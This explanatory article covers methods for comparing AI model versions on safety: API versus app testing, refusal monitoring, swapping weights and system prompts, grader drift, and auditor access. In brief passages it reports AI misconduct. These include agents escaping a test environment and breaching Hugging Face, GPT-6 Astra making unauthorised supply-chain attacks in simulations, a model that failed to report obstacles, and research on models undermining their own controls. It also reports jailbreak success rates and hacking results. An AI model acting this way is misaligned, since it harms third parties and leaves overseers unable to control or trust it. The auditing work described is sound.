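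OpenAI's general point is that an API test leaves out protections that ChatGPT users have. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a study from McGill University, supports part of this. It covers 420 adversarial conversations in English and French, across six kinds of harm named in a Canadian bill. ChatGPT produced the full harmful content in 62% of the attacks through the API and 38% in the app. Meta AI had no public API at the time, so the audit tested only its app. The app produced the content in 5% of attacks, because a classifier usually blocked the exchange before the model could answer.

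An API test of ChatGPT would have overstated what these attackers could get from the app. The app's extra filters may explain the difference, but so may the models. The researchers tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, whereas the app mostly used the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the safeguards around it.

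The same audit also found that apps are not always safer than APIs. Gemini produced the harmful content in 67% of attacks through the app, compared with 62% through the API.

One reason to test through the API is that other companies build chatbots on it. Their users don't get ChatGPT's router or parental controls unless those companies add something similar, so a harmful answer through the API is a safety failure even if ChatGPT would have blocked it. The API also makes it practical to send the same prompt 20 times or thousands of prompts on a schedule.

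Scale is a weaker reason to use the API when a study is small. CCDH's October comparison needed 240 messages, fewer than half of the roughly 560 that Kirgis and colleagues' assistants entered in the app by hand. Browser automation, which Wang and colleagues used, can handle far more. A group making claims about ChatGPT can at least check a sample of its prompts in the app.

Much of the dispute would disappear if testers stated in their headline claim how they accessed the model. "GPT-5 gave more harmful answers than GPT-4o through the API" and "ChatGPT became less safe" need different evidence. A developer that disputes an API result can run the same prompts in its app and see which model and filters handled each one. OpenAI gave no results of this kind in the statement that Landymore quotes.

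### Monitoring refusals with AI Watchman

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same refusal test about every two weeks. The test uses 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, in English and in Chinese translation. The system sends each page to a model after the words "repeat after me:" and records whether the model refuses. The researchers froze the text of every page so that later edits to Wikipedia could not affect the results.

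They tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in English, and DeepSeek through its "deepseek-chat" API in both languages. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week. In September 2025 the average refusal rates were:

| System | Share of pages refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% |
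| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% |

#### From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5

Dai and colleagues say the fall in refusals from 3.9% to 1.2% confirms OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. However, 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. If those shares apply to the September averages, refusals for other reasons were almost equal, at about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5.

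Discarding all the length refusals would be a mistake, because the stated reason may not be the real one. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, giving its length as the reason, but repeated more than 380 longer texts. Still, the fall in refusals is weak evidence that OpenAI relaxed its content rules, since a model that copies long passages more readily would also refuse less often.

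The method also leaves less explicit refusals out of the refusal rate. GPT-5 sometimes removed sensitive passages or stopped partway through, and DeepSeek once replaced a text about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position. If a new model redacts where the old one refused, the rate falls even though users still don't get the full text.

#### Sudden changes on Israel and abortion

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic had no more than ten pages, so the increase amounted to at most four pages. Neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint showed a similar rise.

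In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", which raised its refusal rate for abortion from 0% to 20%. GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% about a week later. Dai and colleagues note that Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication at the time, but they have no evidence that OpenAI was reacting to it.

To see how much of this might be chance, they sent several of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and an unrelated page, "Skilled worker", never. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and failed to repeat the page in the other 12 runs. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular test had recorded no refusal for that page. At that rate, a single run would show no refusal one time in four.

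These repeats show that GPT-4.1 reliably refused some abortion pages after the increase, but the researchers had only single runs from the earlier dates, so they couldn't measure how often it would have refused those pages before. Dai and colleagues conclude that abortion refusals probably increased. That is a fair reading, but 100 runs from August would have made the case much stronger.

#### The layer behind the changes

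The form of a refusal can help identify its source. GPT-4.1 always refused in ordinary sentences. GPT-5 did too, but sometimes the API returned an error message that OpenAI had limited access to the content for safety reasons. This error probably comes from a filter outside the model, so GPT-5's overall refusal rate combines the model's refusals with the filter's blocks.

GPT-5's new refusals of abortion pages included written explanations, such as a reference to "potentially dangerous procedural details". A blocking filter is therefore unlikely to have caused these refusals or GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel. The cause could still be new weights under the same model name, a changed hidden instruction or different server settings. The study's model names carry no dates, so the names alone can't show that the weights stayed the same.

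AI Watchman also displays a chart of "emulated" ChatGPT results, which count a page as refused if either the GPT model or the moderation endpoint flagged it. The emulation leaves out ChatGPT's system prompt and router, and uses GPT-4.1 for July 2025 and GPT-5 from August. The free accounts that CCDH tested around July ran on GPT-4o, so the fall in the chart between those months reflects a switch from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 that free users of ChatGPT did not experience.

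#### Cost

One round of tests cost about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly tests for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300, and Dai and colleagues warn that repeating the tests enough to measure random variation could multiply this cost by a hundred. It would be cheaper to do what they did for abortion, running every page once and repeating only the pages where something seems to have changed.

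### Comparisons by developers and their evaluators

Developers can identify the models they compare more exactly than outsiders can. For instance, OpenAI labels the two versions of GPT-5 Instant by date in its October 2025 addendum. The addendum's scores are therefore better evidence about the two models than about ChatGPT, where the routing also changed.

When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI also reported that a new training method, safe completion, had improved both safety and helpfulness. The method trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, whereas older models learned mainly whether to refuse a request. OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with its earlier reasoning model o3, using both the production models and controlled experiments, but only the controlled experiments can isolate the training method's effect.

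OpenAI's result and CCDH's finding can both be true. OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, while CCDH compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They also used different prompts and definitions of harm. Under safe completion, a model may answer part of a sensitive request and add warnings. OpenAI could score such an answer as safe, while CCDH dismissed warnings next to dangerous content as a "token gesture".

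OpenAI's 2026 account of GPT-6.2 Astra separates the model from the system prompt more clearly. The rise in unreported obstacles was a change in the model, and extra instructions in the system prompt reduced it in Codex.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, also compares the hacking ability of recent models. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges involving real systems, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Before attributing the whole increase to the weights, readers would need to know whether the same cybersecurity filters applied to both models, because a filter that stopped GPT-5.6 Sol during an attempt would make the model look less able than it was.

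*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request. The near-zero rates could come from the models' training, a separate classifier or both, so the models alone might comply more often than these results suggest.

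### GPT-6 with the safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, states explicitly in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, that it tested the models with their safeguards off. Both compromised a simulated company network without help in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

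A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model tries to carry out an attack from first access to final goal. AISI's ranges lack the active defenders, security tools and penalties for triggering alerts that an attacker would face at a well-protected company. In the December test, a setup error also gave the models more starting access than AISI intended.

AISI had removed the safeguards, so no filter could hide what the models were able to do. This makes the result much closer to a measurement of the weights than a test of ChatGPT would be. It supports the claim that the GPT-6 models can break into a hardened but undefended network, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary ChatGPT user could get them to do so, because that also depends on the safeguards.

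Other parts of the configuration still affect the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol did not have the same extra access, the setup error accounts for some of the difference. In another study, AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes both its measured ability and how fast AI appears to progress. Testing an old model with a low limit and a new one with a high limit would exaggerate the improvement.

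AISI also compares how models tend to behave. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Instructions can affect a model's behaviour more easily than its abilities, so these comparisons depend even more on giving every model the same system prompt.

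### The main comparisons side by side

The table includes the two studies of both apps and APIs by Kirgis, Scarso and their colleagues.

| Comparison | Access and identifiers | System prompt and filters | Dates | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | API; dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Default prompt; any filters unseen | March and June 2023 | The June GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions |
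| CCDH, GPT-4o and GPT-5 | API, according to OpenAI; news articles give no identifiers | News articles give no details | Published October 2025 | More offers to continue from GPT-5; an uncertain rise in harmful answers |
| Dai and colleagues | APIs; undated names | API filters active; moderation endpoint also tested separately | July to September 2025 | Changes in API refusals, with no single confirmed cause |
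| Kirgis and colleagues | ChatGPT app and API; one API name was an alias | App's own layers, absent or different in the API | August to October 2025 | GPT-5 was less harmful than GPT-4o, by an amount that depended on the route |
| Scarso and colleagues | Web and API; matched by product name | Hidden on the web | October 2025 to February 2026 | Web and API answers changed at different times |
| Steel and colleagues | Apps and APIs; ChatGPT's app used other models | Full safeguards in the apps, fewer in the APIs | Published June 2026 | How well each deployed product resisted attacks |
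| OpenAI, GPT-5 Instant | Internal test; versions labelled by date | OpenAI's test setup | August and October 2025 versions | The newer model did better on most of OpenAI's difficult cases |
| OpenAI, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Production models and controlled experiments | OpenAI's test setup | Published August 2025 | Safe-completion training improved OpenAI's safety scores |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 models | Named models on a simulated network | Safeguards off for the GPT-6 models | Published December 2026 | The GPT-6 models can attack an undefended network |

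## Designing a version comparison that separates the layers

Testing two snapshots under one fixed system prompt can show whether the model changed, and repeatedly testing the app through ordinary accounts can show whether what users see has changed. To explain a change in the app, researchers need to run both kinds of test at the same time and, if possible, an experiment that swaps the layers.

### Two versions through the API and in the app

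Suppose a team sends the same harmful requests to an old and a new version of a model, through both the API and the chat app. The table shows invented rates of harmful answers.

| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| Chat app | 8% | 9% | +1 point |

The interaction is the difference between the two changes:

(9 − 8) − (12 − 20) = +9 points

The interaction term measures how much the new version's effect depends on the access surface. Here the new version did 8 points better through the API and 1 point worse in the app, so it has no single effect. The average improvement of 3.5 points is not what a company building on the API or a person using the app would see.

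Some interactions disappear when the change is measured in a different unit. If the app's rate had fallen from 8% to 4.8%, the API and app rates would have changed by different numbers of percentage points, but both would have fallen by 40%. Changing the unit does not remove the interaction when one rate falls and the other rises.

The four rates could have several causes. If the app differed from the API only in its filters, those filters let through 40% of the old model's harmful answers (8 out of 20) and 75% of the new model's (9 out of 12). The developer may have loosened the filters, or the new model's remaining harmful answers may be harder to detect. A different system prompt or router in the app could also produce these rates.

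Measuring an interaction, here the difference between the app's change and the API's, takes a larger sample than measuring a single change, because it combines the errors of four rates instead of two. With 100 independent requests per rate, the interaction's 95% confidence interval is 9 ± 12.7 points, which includes zero. With 500 requests per rate, the interval is 9 ± 5.7 points, which excludes zero, but the interval for the app's own change is 1 ± 3.5 points, which still includes it. The team could then report that the app improved less than the API, but not that the app became worse.

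### Swapping the weights and the system prompt

To separate two layers, researchers can test all four combinations of old and new. In this invented example, a developer replaced the weights and the system prompt in the same release:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 20% | 12% |
| New weights | 10% | 8% |

The release cut the rate of harmful answers by 12 points, from 20% to 8%. How much of that drop is attributed to each layer depends on which layer the researchers change first.

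| Order of the changes | Effect of the weights | Effect of the prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights first | −10 (20 to 10) | −2 (10 to 8) | −12 |
| Prompt first | −4 (12 to 8) | −8 (20 to 12) | −12 |
| Average of the two | −7 | −5 | −12 |

Economists face the same problem when they divide a change in inequality among its causes. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) shows that the two orders agree only when the interaction is zero. Here the interaction is 8 − 10 − 12 + 20 = +6 points. The new weights alone would cut the rate by 10 points and the new prompt alone by 8, but together they cut it by 12 instead of 18 because their benefits overlap. In each order, the layer that changes first gets credit for the whole overlap, while averaging the two orders splits it equally between the layers.

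The average is an example of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. With more than two layers, the method averages each layer's contribution over every possible order. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), a study of the growth of service industries, uses the method for six components because it treats them all alike and their contributions add up exactly to the total.

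An average can also hide a reversal, as *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns. If new weights cut harmful answers by 10 points under the old prompt but raised them by 4 under the new prompt, the average would show a 3-point drop, even though the new weights made the current product, which uses the new prompt, worse. Researchers should therefore publish all four rates along with any average.

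Averaging makes most sense when both layers change at once. In April 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt before it restored the earlier weights, so calculating the prompt's effect first would show what each step of that repair achieved. A developer deciding whether to bring back an old prompt doesn't need to divide the change between the layers. In the example, the developer would compare the current 8% with the 10% that the new weights gave under the old prompt.

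The number of combinations doubles with each extra layer. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports a test of all 32 combinations of five components added to an AI agent. The way the components interfered with one another reversed between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one. An attribution that holds for one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

#### Who can run the swap

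Outsiders can run this swap if they have access to both model snapshots and the text of both prompts. Among the major chatbots, Claude comes closest to meeting these conditions. As long as Anthropic keeps two snapshots on its API, anyone can combine each with either published prompt, although the published texts omit the tool instructions. The test would measure the effects of those texts on the API, but not everything that changed on claude.ai.

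Researchers have more control over models with downloadable weights, since they can run both versions on their own machines indefinitely. But for most of these models, as for ChatGPT, outsiders have no official copy of the app's prompt, so they would have to use a leaked one.

Only the developer can swap the app's private filters, router, memory system or unpublished instructions. It is also the only one that can reconstruct last month's app, provided it kept a record of every layer.

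### Controls that make the comparison fair

#### Timing and reference models

Sending all the requests within seconds of one another, as Wang and colleagues did, makes an update unlikely between testing one version and testing the other. In a study that lasts months, researchers should also retest the old version whenever they test a new one. Suppose the old version gave harmful answers to 20% of requests in March and the new one to 12% in September. If the old version gives them to 17% when retested in September, the difference between the versions is 5 points, not 8, and something else in the test or the service accounts for the other 3.

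Such drift can happen even under a fixed model name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tracked a Claude 4.6 model whose identifier Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. One component of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have missed the change. The amount of reasoning changed too. In June the model reasoned before 59% of its answers, but when the researchers later tried to restore the June behaviour by raising the effort setting, it reasoned before all of them.

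An unchanged reference model helps researchers find the source of a drift in scores. They can run the same test in every round on an open-weight model kept on their own machine. If its score moves beyond the usual variation between runs, the cause is probably their own script or grading. Testing a local model cannot detect a change on the developer's servers, so an old API snapshot is a useful second reference.

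A cheaper check can detect API changes between full tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token of output, records the log probabilities (the logarithms of the chances the model gave to possible tokens) and compares their averages over time. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only where an API returns log probabilities, and it doesn't identify what changed or whether the change matters for safety.

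#### Repeated runs and accounts

Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between more prompts and more runs of each prompt. Suppose they can send 1,000 messages to a version that gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and half the variance comes from differences between prompts. Running 200 prompts five times gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while running 1,000 prompts once gives 1.3. More prompts give a more precise average, but repeats show which prompts the new version handles differently and how much of a difference could be chance.

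*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports an experiment that ran each combination of model and prompt 20 or 30 times, using one model through an API and another on a local machine. The experiment excluded runs that ended in a refusal or an API error, but a safety study has to keep both kinds.

Fresh accounts suit tests that try to separate the layers, because they have no memories or earlier warnings. They are less suited to measuring exposure, since most users have a history. In either case, researchers should test the versions and prompts in random order. Otherwise, if the developer tightens its checks on an account halfway through, the version tested last will look more cautious.

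#### Graders and stored answers

A change in the grader can look like a change in the product. Let p be the true rate of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The measured rate is

s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s at 90% and f at 5%, true rates of 20% and 12% become measured rates of 22.0% and 15.2%, so a fall of 8 points is measured as 6.8. If the company behind the grading model updates it between the two rounds and f rises to 10%, the new version's measured rate becomes 19.6%, and the measured fall shrinks to 2.4 points.

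Researchers can prevent this by storing every raw answer and regrading both versions' answers with the same grader. They should also store the error codes, finish reasons and displayed model names. Human graders should receive the answers in random order, without the version names.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that researchers keep a fixed set of items with known labels and rerun it whenever the grading model or its settings change. If agreement with the known labels dropped, they would know before they regraded thousands of answers.

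### What to report

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that every audit finding should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which people use the model. If one of these changes materially, the finding should lose its status until someone reviews it. For a version comparison, a full record would include:

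| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Access surface | App, developer's API, third-party host or local copy |
| Model | Name requested, name returned or displayed, and whether it is a snapshot or an alias |
| Time | Date and time of each request |
| Account | Plan, region, stated age, memory and whether the account was new |
| System prompt | Full text sent, and any hidden text the researchers know about |
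| Settings | Tools, web search, temperature and reasoning effort |
| Filters | Thresholds, and how the study counted blocks, errors and switches to another model |
| Sample | Prompts, number of runs and order |
| Grading | Grader's exact version, instructions and agreement with humans |
| References | Scores of the unchanged model and the retested old version |
| Results | Rates for every combination, and both versions' results on each prompt |

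Reasoning effort belongs on the list because developers don't always run all their tests at the same setting. OpenAI ran its safety tests for the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning setting in the product, to reflect most usage, and its capability tests at the highest. An outside team that ran safety tests at high effort could get different rates from the same model.

### Obstacles

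Before a developer retires a model, researchers can collect its answers to a broad set of prompts and grade them again later. They can't rerun a retired model under a new system prompt, so they have to swap system prompts between versions while both are available.

Apps make it hard even to identify the version being tested. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a comparison of seven Claude models through the web interface, which displays no permanent version identifier, so the researchers had to rely on the visible model names and the time of each test. They collected the answers by hand.

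Automation would be faster, but Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may forbid it. They also sent no more than 150 queries in three hours to avoid burdening the services. At that rate, running 1,000 prompts five times each would take 100 hours. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would protect good-faith researchers from legal or contractual penalties if they followed established practices.

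A/B tests, in which a developer gives different accounts different versions of a product, are harder to deal with. If 10% of accounts receive an experimental version at random, a team with five accounts has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing it. If one of the five receives it, the experimental version will produce 20% of the team's answers, double its share among users. Using more accounts reduces the problem, and recording which account produced each answer lets researchers look for an account that behaves differently.

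### Proposals for better access

Most audits examine either a model on its own or a finished application. *Caught in the Cascade* (Neumann and Singh, 2025) argues that both approaches miss the layers in between, such as system prompts, memory, knowledge bases and safety filters. Its research agenda includes methods for following a message through these layers and tests of how behaviour changes when the layers are combined differently. The swap of weights and prompts is a small version of such a test.

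In their 2026 follow-up, Neumann and Singh explain why the middle layers may be hard to analyze this way. They borrow a comparison between a salad, whose ingredients a person can pick out, and a blended soup. The parts of an AI system can form loops or run only under certain conditions, so replacing one part changes what the others do. A swap would still measure each combination correctly, but the points assigned to a layer would apply only to the combinations tested. Both papers are conceptual, so they don't measure the size of these effects in a commercial chatbot.

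#### An API that reproduces the app

Developers could offer researchers an API endpoint that applies the same system prompt, filters, router and tools as the app. Each response could include the name of the model that answered and the version number of every other layer. OpenAI's "chat-latest" alias covers only the model.

If callers could also choose an older version of each layer, they could run the full swap without reading the prompt. This would answer developers' main objection to publishing their instructions. But an attacker could use the same controls to find the weakest layer, so developers would probably limit the endpoint to approved researchers.

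Researchers would also need to check that the endpoint matched the app. Wang and colleagues point out that the data social media platforms give auditors may not accurately reflect what users see. Running a sample of the same prompts in the app would reveal large differences.

#### Access for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors non-public information and, for some claims, versions of a system without its safety guardrails. They also want automated monitoring of API behaviour and configuration changes. An auditor with this access and monitoring could distinguish changes in the model from changes in its safeguards, and date each one.

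More queries can sometimes make up for less access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits with different amounts of model access, data and computing power. Data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internal workings for estimating how differently a model treats two groups, but access mattered more for detecting a company that reported false responses. Both tests used small classifiers, so the results are only suggestive for chatbots, but a similar division probably applies to version comparisons. A large sample from the app can measure exposure precisely, but it cannot establish which hidden layer changed, however large it is.

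*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act calls for audits but offers little guidance on where in a system they should take place. The Act therefore does little to settle how much access auditors should get.

Outside access can be very narrow. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

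OpenAI has since announced longer projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside organisations that will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people on whether models try to undermine their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Neither project is designed to compare ChatGPT's layers across versions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

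According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has begun to receive "employee-like access" at the company. That might be enough to run a full swap, but METR's published work there has concerned larger risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. The same terms would suit a test of a chatbot's layers, because the auditor could publish the rate for each combination while the developer kept its prompts secret.
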